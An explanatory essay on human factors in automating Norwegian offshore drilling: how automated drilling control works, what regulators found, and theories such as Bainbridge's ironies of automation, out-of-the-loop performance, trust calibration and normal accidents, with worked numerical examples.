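# Human factors in introducing automated and autonomous systems into high-hazard industry

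## Offshore drilling and the work that automation changes

Human factors is the study of how people interact with equipment, tasks and organisations, and the use of that knowledge in design. In high-hazard industries such as oil drilling, nuclear power, mining, refining and aviation, much of the field's work concerns what happens when a company automates a task and the people who used to perform it stay on to supervise the machine. They must take over in situations it cannot handle. Offshore drilling in Norway is a good place to study this change because researchers have interviewed the people who build and use the new systems, and the safety regulator publishes detailed inspection reports.

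### The driller's job

A rig drills a well by rotating a long string of steel pipe with a bit at its lower end. The string hangs from the top drive, a motor that turns the pipe while a hoist raises and lowers it in the derrick. Pumps send drilling mud, a weighted fluid, down through the pipe. The mud leaves at the bit and flows back up through the annulus, the gap between the pipe and the wall of the well, carrying the crushed rock. The driller runs these machines from a cabin at the drill floor.

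Drilling proceeds in steps of about 30 metres, the length of a "stand" of two or three pipes. Before automation, the driller operated the controls by hand for most of each step. On many modern rigs, according to the trade publication NS Energy, those controls are joysticks on the driller's chair. The driller lowered the bit, set the rotation and the mud flow, and corrected both as the rock changed. At the end of the stand, the driller stopped the pumps, one machine fetched the next stand from the rack, another (the "iron roughneck") screwed it on, and the driller brought the pumps back up. To replace a worn bit, the driller had to pull the whole string of pipe out and run it in again, a process called tripping. In a 3,000-metre well, that meant about a hundred stands each way.

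Automated drilling control (ADC) is software that runs parts of this process. The driller starts a sequence, and the software moves the pipe, sets the flow or holds the weight on the bit. *Driller engagement, feedback essential in human-centered approach to automation design* (Whiteside, 2023) describes drillers who used to adjust rotation and flow by hand and now follow automated processes across several screens while also watching the drill floor. The equipment maker NOV described the same change ten years earlier in *The Role of the Human Operator In future drilling operations* (2013). One diagram shows ordinary drilling, in which the driller collects information from a written procedure, types values into the control system and drills. Another shows the future system, in which the well plan reaches the control system as data and the driller's tasks include authorising it and monitoring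 what follows.

At the 2023 conference that Whiteside covered, Kristian Solheim Teigen of the Norwegian regulator said that some long-time users of advanced automation no longer have the same "feel" for the operation. This matters because the driller is still responsible for stepping in if something goes wrong in the well.

### Pressure in the well

Rock far below the seabed holds water, oil or gas under pressure. The mud has to press back harder than those fluids do, but not so hard that it cracks the rock. For mud at rest, the pressure depends only on its density and on the vertical depth:

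pressure (bar) = 0.0981 × density (kg/l) × vertical depth (m)

The constant is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s², converted to these units. Vertical depth can be much less than the length of the well, because many wells run sideways for kilometres.

If the mud pressure falls below the pressure of the fluids in the rock, those fluids flow into the well, which is called a kick. An uncontrolled kick can become a blowout, in which oil or gas escapes from the well. If the mud pressure rises above the fracture pressure, the rock splits and mud drains into it. The column of mud may then drop, which lowers the pressure and can cause a kick from another layer. A well is lost when either problem forces the crew to plug it or drill a new path around the damaged part. The blowout preventer is the second barrier after the mud, a stack of large valves that can close around the pipe or cut through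 it.

The formula applies only to mud at rest. Once the pumps run, friction in the annulus adds to the pressure at the bottom. Lowering the pipe too fast also raises the pressure (surge), and pulling it up too fast reduces it (swab). According to *Drilling Automation Saves Rig Time and Safeguards Against Human Error* in JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, the mud sets to a gel within seconds of the pumps stopping, which keeps the rock fragments from sinking. The gel grows stronger with time, and restarting the pumps means breaking it, so a hasty start can produce a pressure peak.

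Suppose, for example, that at a vertical depth of 3,000 metres the fluids in the rock are at 438 bar and the rock fractures at 453 bar. Mud of 1.50 kg/l gives a safe 441 bar at rest, but if friction adds 20 bar during pumping, the pressure reaches 461 bar and the rock fractures. Thinning the mud to 1.45 kg/l gives a safe 447 bar with the pumps on, but only 427 bar at rest, so the well takes a kick every time the pumps stop for a new stand of pipe. No mud density is safe in both conditions, because friction adds more than the 15 bar between the two limits.

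Managed pressure drilling avoids this problem. The crew seals the top of the annulus and leads the returning mud through an adjustable valve. When the pumps stop and the 20 bar of friction disappears, the valve closes far enough to hold 20 bar at the surface, and the pressure at the bottom stays at 447 bar. A control system has to replace the friction with surface pressure smoothly at every connection. In *Reporting of incidents in automated systems during drilling operations*, a study by the research institute SINTEF for the Norwegian regulator, Ottermo, Wille and colleagues (2021) point out that if the string moves too fast, the valves and pumps cannot compensate quickly or accurately enough, so the same surge and swab return.

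Small corrections matter in such wells. *Drilling automation can now integrate predictive intelligence for faster decision making* (Welmer, 2026) describes a steeply angled Norwegian well where built-up rock fragments had narrowed the annulus. The crew rotated the pipe faster to clear them, and the equivalent circulating density (the mud density that would give the same pressure without friction) fell from 1.482 to 1.466. At a vertical depth of 3,000 metres, that would reduce the pressure by nearly 5 bar, a third of the window in the example above. Welmer is chief technology officer at Sekal, which sells the model the crew used, so he had reason to pick a case that went well.

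### The parts of automated drilling control

ADC is a family of products that Welmer describes in layers. The bottom layer, machine control, lets the driller steer one or several machines from the cabin and keeps them within their mechanical limits. Above it, a drilling control system carries out fixed sequences, such as a planned tripping schedule, in the same way whatever the state of the well. The top layer uses physical models of the fluid flow, heat and mechanical forces in the well to recalculate the limits as conditions change, and adjusts speed, flow or rotation to stay within them.

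Driller's assist applies these limits while a person operates the controls. When the driller pulls the joystick, the software caps the hoisting speed before the swab becomes dangerous. JPT lists related functions on a North Sea rig: automated pump starts, automated friction tests, and safety triggers that act during manual work.

Early kick detection depends on the models as well. Traditionally, a crew notices a kick because more mud comes back than went in and the level in the mud tanks rises. *Automatisering og autonome systemer* (Johnsen, Holen and colleagues, 2020), another SINTEF study for the regulator, describes the newer method, in which a program computes the flow and pressure the well should show with no inflow or loss and compares them with measurements in real time. This can reveal a difference before the tank level does. Whether a person watches for the difference or the program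 raises the alarm, the method needs a good model and working sensors. Sensors near the bit normally send their readings up through the mud or the rock. Pipe with a built-in cable carries far more data with less delay, but is much more expensive.

On the drill floor, robots and other machines take over pipe handling. A crane moves single pipes from the store, a conveyor brings them to the floor, another machine tips them upright, and the iron roughneck joins them. The control system has to keep these machines from colliding. Mud mixing can also be automated. Johnsen and colleagues describe it as traditionally a manual job for two to four people, and cite tests on the Valhall field of a system that runs the whole process with minimal supervision.

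Specialists in onshore centres follow the data, run the models and advise the driller, and in some operations they supervise the steering of the bit. Johnsen and colleagues expect such work to spread over several sites, with one group responsible for the models, another for planning and a third for operations. They warn that this will change roles and responsibilities and may affect the quality of the work.

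### The companies involved

An oil company runs the field, pays for the well and hires the rig. A drilling contractor owns or runs the rig and employs the driller. Equipment makers and software firms supply the control systems. Service companies such as Halliburton and SLB steer the well, measure it and run many of the onshore centres. Norway's regulator, Havtil (called the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway until 2024), inspects both the oil company and the drilling contractor.

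Under the contracts described in *Two thousand jobs maintained through four-year drilling contracts* (2024), the Norwegian oil company Equinor uses drilling contractors on 19 of its fixed installations, including Odfjell on Johan Sverdrup, Archer on the three Gullfaks platforms and KCA Deutag on Heidrun. Around 2,500 people work on platforms and mobile rigs under separate agreements for specialist services, according to Equinor's *NOK 17 billion for continued drilling on the Norwegian continental shelf* (2026).

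The mobile rig Askepott, which KCA Deutag ran for Equinor, is the best-documented case. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Report after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022) lists NOV and Sekal as the main technology suppliers. NOV's product Novos connects the parts of the system and provides the screens. Equinor bought the system and required Novos in its contracts with several other drilling contractors, starting with Odfjell and Transocean in 2018. Contractors could also license and install ADC themselves. *Transocean Automates Six Floaters* (Pai, 2019) reports that Transocean agreed to do so on five rigs.

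A driller may work for one company, use software that a second required and a third wrote, and get advice by telephone from a fourth. The inspectors on Askepott heard that the companies expected the crew to monitor the process and intervene when required, even as automation increased. They concluded that in a number of cases the system did not present information in a way that allowed this. Part of the difficulty is commercial. Grace Fosdick of the drilling contractor Nabors told the 2023 conference that each new supplier on a rig can add another screen to the cabin, unless the companies agree to run their programs on a common system.

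### Automated, autonomous and the degrees between

An automated system carries out tasks by rules fixed in advance, while an autonomous system chooses its own actions in situations that nobody has fully specified. The industry often uses the two words interchangeably, as Johnsen and colleagues note, and this makes products sound more advanced than they are. A program that recalculates the safe hoisting speed every second is automated even though it adapts to the well, because it follows rules that its makers wrote beforehand.

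The degree of automation is how much of the perceiving, analysing, deciding and acting a machine does. Johnsen and colleagues use a five-level scale based on one from the car industry. The last column of the table below adds a drilling example to each level.

| Level | The person | The system | Example in drilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. None | Performs all operations | Warns and protects | The driller hoists by joystick; a stop keeps the top drive from travelling too far |
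| 2. Limited support | Controls | Guides and supports | A screen shows the highest safe tripping speed, and the driller chooses the speed |
| 3. Tactical | Watches all the time | Controls within well-defined limits | Software trips the pipe while the driller follows it |
| 4. Strategic | Responds when the system asks | Works by itself and can hand back control | Software steers the bit and calls an engineer only when the well leaves its planned path |
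| 5. Autonomous | Takes no part | Works by itself and goes to a safe state on failure | A hypothetical rig that detects a kick and secures the well with nobody involved |

Johnsen and colleagues call the scale coarse, and a rig rarely operates at just one level. NOV's 2013 scheme gives each small task its own setting, from fetching a pipe to landing the bit on the bottom. In "manual" a person does the task. In "approve" the machine waits for consent, in "veto" it proceeds unless someone objects, and in "auto" it proceeds without human intervention. The difference between "approve" and "veto" is large for the driller, because a moment's inattention stops the machine in "approve" but lets it continue in "veto".

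A North Sea trial on two wells, completed in July 2024, ran the same program in three such settings. Whitfield (2025), in *North Sea pilot shows potential for interoperability between different automation systems*, describes the program, an "orchestrator" from Halliburton that combines advice from other programs. Their advice may conflict, for instance when one recommends slower rotation to reduce vibration and another recommends faster drilling. The orchestrator's calculations could be identical in all three settings, but the driller's role differed. In shadow mode, the driller did not see the recommendations, so that engineers could first check whether they were stable and relevant. In advisory mode, the driller had to approve each change. In active mode, the recommendations went straight to the rig's control system, and the driller could take back control at any time.

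### The case for automating

The drill floor is dangerous because heavy pipe moves overhead and the machines can crush a person. Each task that a robot takes over removes a reason for people to be there. Automated mud mixing also keeps people away from chemicals. Johnsen and colleagues report that the tests on Valhall showed promise for the working environment, mixing, emissions and cost.

A less obvious benefit is consistency. Software starts the pumps the same way every time, whereas the sequence varies slightly between drillers, and even for one driller at four in the morning. Johnsen and colleagues add that this repetition makes deviations easier to spot, because a change in the measurements then indicates a change in the well rather than in the driller's actions. Together with the models, it should allow earlier detection of kicks and other trouble. Finer pressure control also makes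 it possible to drill wells whose pressure windows are too narrow for conventional methods. Manual drilling is a poor baseline for judging safety in such wells, and Ottermo and colleagues cite earlier SINTEF work which found that conventional drilling close to the limits can often be the more dangerous choice.

The North Sea system saves up to 10% of rig time per well, according to JPT's summary, through quicker connections, automated pump starts and fewer unplanned events. Equinor's agreement with Transocean, described in *Securing rig capacity for high production on the Norwegian continental shelf*, assumes a day rate just below 400,000 US dollars. At that rate, a 10% saving on a 40-day well would be worth about 1.6 million dollars in rig hire alone, though 10% is the best result and a typical well may save less.

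The evidence for these benefits is stronger for speed than for safety. Suppliers have measured speed many times. The arguments for safety are sensible and follow from how the systems work, but published performance figures seldom include injuries avoided or kicks caught early. Johnsen and colleagues conclude from several industries that automation has generally succeeded where companies introduced it gradually, in well-defined areas and together with the users.

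### How far drilling automation had come by late 2026

On the Norwegian shelf, ordinary ADC was well established. An Equinor speaker quoted in Offshore's *SPE/IADC 2021* (2021) said that the company and its contractors had put the technology on 14 rigs, and compared it to cruise control in a car. Counts vary depending on what they include. The 2022 audit found that at least eight facilities had adopted Novos, the NOV product, while Havtil (2025) names five where it was in use at that time.

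Novos came into wide use before the companies had finished testing it. Technology qualification means showing, by stated criteria and tests, that a new system meets requirements in its real conditions of use. At a meeting with Havtil in September 2025, Equinor confirmed that it was using Novos on several facilities, planned to use it on more, and still classed it as "ready for first use". Havtil called it a serious breach of the regulations to extend the system to further facilities without completing qualification. In December 2025 it ordered Equinor to complete qualification by 1 June 2026, and before using Novos on any more facilities.

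The most advanced systems combined steering the bit, controlling the rig's machinery and keeping within the pressure limits. Halliburton (2025) announced that it and Sekal had delivered "the world's first automated on-bottom drilling system" on a well for Equinor. "On-bottom" refers to the time when the bit is cutting rock, so the claim does not cover tripping. The announcement quotes managers from both suppliers but nobody from Equinor. A technical paper, SPE/IADC 223800, describes the technology, and JPT's *New Papers Show Automated, Autonomous Drilling Systems Headed in Right Direction* credits the paper jointly to Halliburton and Equinor. Whitfield's article on the two-well trial refers readers to the same paper, so it very probably covers the same work, though it does not name the oil company.

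Halliburton's announcement describes precise well placement at the push of a button, whereas in Whitfield's account, remote staff verified each decision the system made. Oddbjørn Kvammen of Halliburton said "we're just scratching the surface". The claim of a first may well be right, but it describes a closely supervised trial at level 3 or perhaps 4. The joint paper identified business models, such as hiring rigs by the day, as a bigger obstacle than the technology.

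Later projects went further. Halliburton reported in July 2026 that it had combined closed-loop rig control with managed pressure drilling on a deepwater exploration well for the oil company Eni, improving drilling efficiency by more than 15%. World Oil's *Halliburton, Eni achieve industry-first closed-loop rig automation in deepwater Indonesia* (2026) quotes only Halliburton. Off Guyana, according to JPT, Halliburton's system used automated steering to place about 470 metres of a well inside the reservoir. Onshore supervision had spread even more widely. Offshore Engineer's *ADNOC, SLB Roll Out AI Platform Across More Than 120 Drilling Rigs* (2026) reports a real-time operations centre for the Abu Dhabi oil company ADNOC. The figure of 120 rigs refers to monitoring and support and does not mean that software drills 120 rigs.

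In Oil & Gas Advancement's *SLB and Equinor Drill Most Autonomous Well Section To-Date*, SLB states that 99% of a 2.6-kilometre section at Equinor's Peregrino C platform in Brazil was drilled in autonomous mode. In a later campaign, which JPT summarises from an SLB paper, people tried to beat the system after two wells at 85% autonomy. The system drilled 25% faster than in advisory mode and 48% faster than the average under manual control. SLB took the measurements itself, but the gap is large, and software can clearly drill faster than people.

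A percentage of metres drilled is still an awkward measure of how much the rig needs its crew. One per cent of 2.6 kilometres is 26 metres. Those metres mean little if the rock was easy and somebody switched modes for convenience, but if the software could not handle the rock, they are where the driller was needed.

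## Theories of why trouble gathers in unexpected situations

When software runs most of a process, people do whatever work is left over. The best-known theory of that leftover work comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Lisanne Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants and aircraft, but her argument applies equally to an automated rig. Later theorists added theories about attention, trust, planning and the way failures combine. All of these theories give reasons to expect trouble in unexpected situations, but only some of their reasons depend on people having become worse at the work.

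### Bainbridge's argument

The argument is that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to remove them from the system, but can automate only the tasks he or she can specify. The operator keeps the rest. Nobody selected these tasks because people do them well, so the operator may be left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for doing them. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and, when it fails, either takes over or calls someone more experienced.

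Taking over requires manual skill. Bainbridge cites studies of operators who had to move a process from one steady value to another. Experienced operators brought the output smoothly to the new level with few adjustments, while beginners overshot and corrected, making it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent a long time watching a machine may control the process like a beginner. The swings also make faults harder to diagnose, because operators cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own last correction.

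It also requires knowledge of how the process behaves, since an unfamiliar fault may call for a response that nobody has used before. People retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their operators had built up under manual control, and that later generations would not have them. Teigen's remark about drillers who had lost their "feel" is consistent with this concern, although it is an impression rather than a measurement.

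Operators also need to know the present state of the plant. An operator in control keeps a running picture of the process, based on earlier predictions and decisions as well as readings. This picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form it. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.

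The last premise is that the operator takes over when something is wrong, so the process probably needs unusual treatment. The operator ought then to be more skilled and less busy than average. But long supervision has made the operator less skilled, and correcting his or her own clumsy control adds to the workload. Bainbridge concludes that automation can give people a task that only someone already in control could do.

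Bainbridge thought that even watching and calling for help was too much to ask of an operator. According to the vigilance research she cites, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, and somebody must notice if the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A control system can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. In managed pressure drilling, for example, the valve could in principle hold the pressure on target during a slow loss of mud until it reached the limit of its travel. If the company installed a computer because it decides faster and uses more data than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can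 judge only whether the results look acceptable.

Some of Bainbridge's premises are better supported than others. When she wrote, research had already shown that unused skills fade and that vigilance is limited, though these findings do not predict how large the loss will be in a particular plant. Her account of the tasks left to people is looser. She accepts that companies also leave work to people because automating it would cost too much, or because the public would not accept a hazardous system without them, and such work need not be difficult. Her argument is strongest for the rare occasions when operators must take over in abnormal conditions.

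Bainbridge's remedies also have limits. The cheapest is a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Operators at one plant she knew of arranged this for themselves by switching the process to manual at night unless management was present. If operators cannot practise on the plant, the company has to provide a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies. Written procedures cannot cover every case either, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

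Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, credits the paper with predicting concerns that later led to incidents and accidents. This judgement, made in hindsight, supports the view that the mechanism is real but does not show how often it operates.

### Losing track of the process

The running picture of the plant that Bainbridge describes resembles what the engineer Mica Endsley calls situation awareness, or knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A driller may see that more mud is returning than the pumps send down, understand that the well is taking in fluid, and foresee how soon the pressure will pass a limit. Each step depends on the one before it, and a driller can see the reading without understanding it.

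Operators are out of the loop when they have lost track of a process because a machine is running it. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, name four consequences of removing people from direct control. Operators miss changes they should notice, trust the computer too much, lose situation awareness and lose manual skill. These problems affect performance in normal operation, but they affect it more when the system fails. Operators then respond more slowly, may not know which correction is needed, and may have forgotten how to make it.

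In their explanation, which adds to Bainbridge's, much of the loss comes from the change in the operator's mental work, even before any skill has had time to fade. A person in control has to plan, choose and act, and so keeps the state of the process in mind. A supervisor watches what the computer does and agrees or disagrees, and so may have the same information on the screen but less reason to work out what it means. The supervisor may also have too much to look at, because there can be more to monitor when there is less to do.

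Kaber and Endsley therefore propose dividing the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assigning each function to the person, the computer or both. Their ten levels of automation are combinations of these assignments. In "batch processing", for instance, the person generates and selects the options and the computer carries them out. Under "supervisory control", the computer generates, selects and implements the options, and the person shares only the monitoring. In their simulation with 30 students, participants completed more tasks when they made the plans and the computer helped to carry them out.

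Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, restates the theory as an "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. More automation can mean additional functions, longer periods of use, higher levels of automation or longer sequences of tasks. Chris Wickens's "lumberjack effect" is the similar idea that automation can improve performance in routine situations but lead to more catastrophic outcomes in non-routine ones. The name suggests a tall tree, which falls harder than a short one.

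The conundrum gives the direction in which readiness changes, but neither statement gives the speed, which turns out to matter a great deal. The loss of readiness also depends on how the system is designed. Endsley attributes the loss to a combination of poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency and lower mental engagement, and cites two large meta-analyses in which automation that showed people more of how it worked reduced out-of-the-loop problems.

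### Trust learned in ordinary conditions

Operators cannot check everything, so how closely they watch an automated system depends partly on how much they trust it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish several ways this can go wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to miss its failures or accept its bad advice. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on people, which makes the operator's role a by-product of the automation, as in the arbitrary collection of tasks Bainbridge describes.

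False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and designers can cause them inadvertently if they ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose that a kick begins during one pipe connection in a thousand, and that an alarm detects 99% of kicks but also sounds at 1% of connections without a kick. In 1,000 connections, it will sound about once for a kick and ten times for nothing. A driller who assumes that the alarm is false will be right about ten times out of eleven, even though the alarm is accurate by most standards.

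*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and reliance as the behaviour that may follow. Much of the later work uses these definitions. An operator can trust a system but leave it off because starting it takes too long, or distrust it but use it because there is too much else to do. The number of hours a crew has a system switched on is therefore a poor measure of how much they trust it.

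Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capability in the situation at hand. Lee and See describe calibration along with two other properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right part of the system at the right time. With functional specificity, trust differs between functions or modes, and with temporal specificity, it changes as capability changes from moment to moment.

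Temporal specificity explains why trust can fail in the situations that matter most. A program might give the right answer in 99.9% of routine situations and 60% of unusual ones. If 2% of situations are unusual, its overall accuracy is 99.1%. An operator who trusts it to that extent is right about the average but greatly overestimates its reliability in unusual situations. More routine experience strengthens that trust without teaching the operator when the program is less reliable.

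The kind of evidence behind the trust matters too. Lee and See distinguish between performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built). A good record is evidence of performance, and almost all of it comes from ordinary days. An operator who understands the process has other evidence to draw on. For example, a driller who knows that the model assumes a clean annulus has a reason to doubt it when rock fragments build up, even if it has never failed before.

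Trust theory does not imply that trusting people are careless. In one experiment that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected more failures than those who scored low. The interviews are the place to find out how far drilling crews trust their systems.

### Work as imagined and work as done

So far "unexpected" has meant unexpected by everyone, but often only the person who wrote the rules didn't expect the situation. In *Can we ever imagine how work is done?*, Hollnagel (2017) distinguishes work as imagined, which is people's assumptions about how work should go, from work as done, which is what happens in a given case or routinely. He traces the idea to French ergonomics of the 1950s.

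The gap between planned and actual work is harmless when people plan their own work, because they notice at once if the plan does not fit and change the plan or the work. It is harder to close when one group plans for another, at a different time and place. Designers and writers of procedures seldom see how their assumptions turn out, and their information may be late, incomplete or partly obsolete. They also make assumptions about the conditions for the work, such as which equipment is in order and who is available. Hollnagel concludes that nobody can prescribe work precisely, in practice or in principle.

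This changes the first step of Bainbridge's argument, because designers can specify only the work as they imagine it. If the crew made small adjustments that no procedure mentioned, such as starting one worn pump more gently than the others, a program built from the procedure will omit them. The program may then fail in a situation that is routine for the crew. Designers could prevent some of the trouble in "unexpected" situations by spending more time on the drill floor, but no amount of simulator training would remove it.

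Hollnagel's claim about principle is too strong to rely on heavily, and his own examples show that the gap varies. He accepts that makers of computer chips and medicines can almost fully control their working conditions, because small deviations have such serious consequences. Drilling a well is at the other end of the range, since nobody knows exactly what the rock is like until the bit has gone through it. The theory gives good reason to expect a gap in drilling, but it does not predict how wide the gap is or how often it leads to harm.

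### Small failures that combine

Even a designer who knew the work perfectly could not foresee every combination of faults. This is the basis of the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* summarises. The theory applies to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that are hard to foresee, as when a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another without slack, so people have little time to stop a failure from spreading. Nuclear plants have both properties, whereas an assembly line is tightly coupled but not complex, and a university is complex but not tightly coupled.

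In such systems, two or more small failures can combine in ways that no designer, procedure or training course anticipated. Perrow calls the resulting accidents normal because the structure of the system makes them inescapable, though they may be very rare. The number of possible combinations supports his argument. A system of 50 components has 1,225 possible pairs of failures and 19,600 groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can test them all.

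The theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four failures occurred together. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made the situation worse by following their training. More than half of the core melted. According to *Accidents, Normal*, all of it might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

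That detail is hard to reconcile with the theories about operators being out of the loop. The newcomer had less of Bainbridge's running mental picture of the process than anyone else in the room, yet saw what the others did not. Close involvement with a process helps if the operators' picture of it is right, but it can also keep them attached to a wrong one. In that case, a second person who comes to the problem fresh may help more than further practice.

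Perrow's chart of industries does not include drilling. Managed pressure drilling is tightly coupled, since the valve has to close as the pumps stop. It is probably also complex when programs from several suppliers use the same sensors, because one bad reading can then cause errors in the control system and the alarm at the same time. Perrow saw the resulting dilemma in other industries. Responses have to be fast, central and fixed in advance because the system is tightly coupled, yet its complexity also requires people near the work who can make sense of something strange. Automation supplies the fast responses but can take away the conditions in which people learn to interpret strange events.

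Perrow's theory applies to fewer accidents than its fame suggests. The entry describes failures of single components as preventable and "vastly more frequent" than the kind of accident Perrow described. It classes Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as avoidable accidents in which people made large mistakes. According to a rival school, High Reliability Theory, training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level can keep hazardous systems safe. Scott Sagan compared the two theories on accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system and found that Perrow's explained them better, partly because the organisations often failed to learn.

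### A selection effect or a loss of readiness

The theories so far offer two explanations of why failures gather in unexpected situations. The first is a selection effect, in which automation has removed the routine failures, so the remaining ones look concentrated in rare situations. The second is a loss of readiness, in which operators handle rare situations worse than they used to. Bainbridge's first step, that designers automate what they can specify, is enough to explain the selection effect, but only her later steps, about skill, knowledge and timing, imply a loss of readiness.

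In an invented example, a plant has 1,000 disturbances a year. Operators mishandle 0.1% of the 980 routine ones and 5% of the 20 unexpected ones. The company then installs automation that cuts the failure rate for routine disturbances to 0.01%.

| | Routine failures per year | Unexpected failures per year | Total | Share in unexpected situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 51% |
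| After, operators as good as before | 0.098 | 1.00 | 1.098 | 91% |
| After, operators mishandle 10% of unexpected cases | 0.098 | 2.00 | 2.098 | 95% |

In the second row, the share of failures that occur in unexpected situations rises from half to about nine in ten, even though nobody's performance has worsened and total failures have fallen by 45%. An investigator who read only the accident reports might wrongly conclude that automation had made the operators worse. In the third row, automation has made them worse, and the plant has slightly more failures than before.

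The automation prevents 0.98 − 0.098 = 0.882 routine failures a year. That gain disappears if operators mishandle 0.882 more unexpected disturbances a year. With 20 such disturbances a year, this is an increase of 4.4 percentage points, from 5% to about 9.4%.

This treats all failures as equally serious. If a failure in an unexpected situation does *k* times as much harm as a routine one, the break-even rate becomes

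5% + 4.41% / *k*

For *k* = 10, it is just over 5.4%. Automation that prevents many small failures can therefore do more harm than good even if it reduces readiness very slightly, provided that the rare failures are much worse. This can happen in drilling, where a dropped connection causes some delay but a blowout can destroy the rig.

The share of failures that occur in unexpected situations cannot distinguish the two explanations, because 91% and 95% look the same in any real set of accidents. The proportion of unexpected disturbances that people mishandle can, because a pure selection effect leaves it at 5% and a loss of readiness raises it. Calculating that proportion requires a count of the disturbances that operators handled well, which few organisations keep. *Accidents, Normal* points out that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame A and B, and nobody looks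 at the plants that had both and no accident. Hollnagel similarly complains that people examine work as done after a failure but hardly ever when it has gone well. Endsley cites 26 airline accidents from 1972 to 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand the automation, but even a careful count of failures like this one doesn't show how often pilots handled such situations well.

Even a rise in the proportion mishandled does not prove that operators' readiness has faded. Suppose that ten of the 20 unexpected disturbances are fairly easy, with 2% mishandled, and ten are hard, with 8% mishandled. The average is 5%. Once the automation can handle the easy ones, operators meet only the hard ones and the proportion rises to 8%, although their ability has not changed. This is the selection effect again, now among the unexpected disturbances. A fair comparison would present the same disturbance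 to people who have been supervising and people who have been in control, preferably assigned to those roles at random. Another test is to give operators regular hands-on practice, which should lower the proportion again if readiness has faded, whereas a selection effect gives no reason to expect a return to the old level.

A single site will rarely have enough records to answer the question. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% rate from a 10% rate at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher needs about 435 unexpected disturbances with automation and as many without. At a site with 20 such disturbances a year, collecting them would take nearly 22 years with automation and another 22 without. Laboratory and simulator studies are attractive because researchers can produce the rare events on demand.

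### Whether better automation removes the problem

The main objection to all these theories is that the set of unexpected situations shrinks over time. Engineers study each failure and add a rule or a better model, so the system can later handle that case by itself. On this view, trouble gathers in unexpected situations only temporarily, and the solution is more automation.

The invented plant shows that the objection is a serious one. If improved automation reliably handled half of the 20 unexpected disturbances, operators could mishandle 10% of the other ten and the total would be 1.098, the same as if their skills had not declined. The plant does better than before automation as long as the number of unexpected disturbances multiplied by the proportion mishandled stays below 1.88. With one such disturbance a year, it would do better even if the operators failed every time. Failures can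 therefore fall while operators become less ready, so evidence that operators have lost skill does not by itself show that the automation was a mistake. Severity also matters, however, because one blowout a year would be worse than two jammed pipes.

Bainbridge also limited her argument in ways that support the objection. If a company can shut a process down simply and cheaply, the system should do so automatically, so nobody has to take over. If a failure develops within a few seconds, no operator could help. She held that such a plant needs a reliable automatic response, and that a company should not build it if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. If alarms are frequent, operators get practice in their ordinary work. The problem she described is most acute in processes that are hard to stop and whose failures are rare but slow enough for a person to make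 a difference. Much of drilling fits this description. A crew can stop the pumps, but doing so changes the pressure in the well, and closing the blowout preventer contains a kick without removing it.

The first of two replies to the objection is that engineers can add unexpected situations as well as remove them. Every added function brings its own faults and new ways of interacting with the rest of the system, as the safety device did at Three Mile Island. A company has to test an improvement to find out whether it removes more unexpected situations than it creates.

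The other reply is Endsley's. If her conundrum is right, the proportion mishandled rises as the automation improves, so the result depends on which changes faster. She extends this to artificial intelligence with five "ironies", which the Norwegian regulator presented to the oil industry in Havtil's *Five AI paradoxes*:

- Artificial intelligence is still not that intelligent, and does poorly in situations unlike those in its training data.
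- The more intelligent and adaptive it is, the less people can understand it. A system that learns has no plain list of rules to inspect, and its behaviour may change after its users have formed a picture of it.
- The more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its shortcomings. They would have to know when their own awareness is poor, and usually do not.
- The more intelligent it is, the more obscure it becomes, so that people cannot tell where its limits and biases lie or when to use it.
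- The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to judge whether to trust it, because fluent language hides the usual signs of doubt, such as a missing source or conflicting data.

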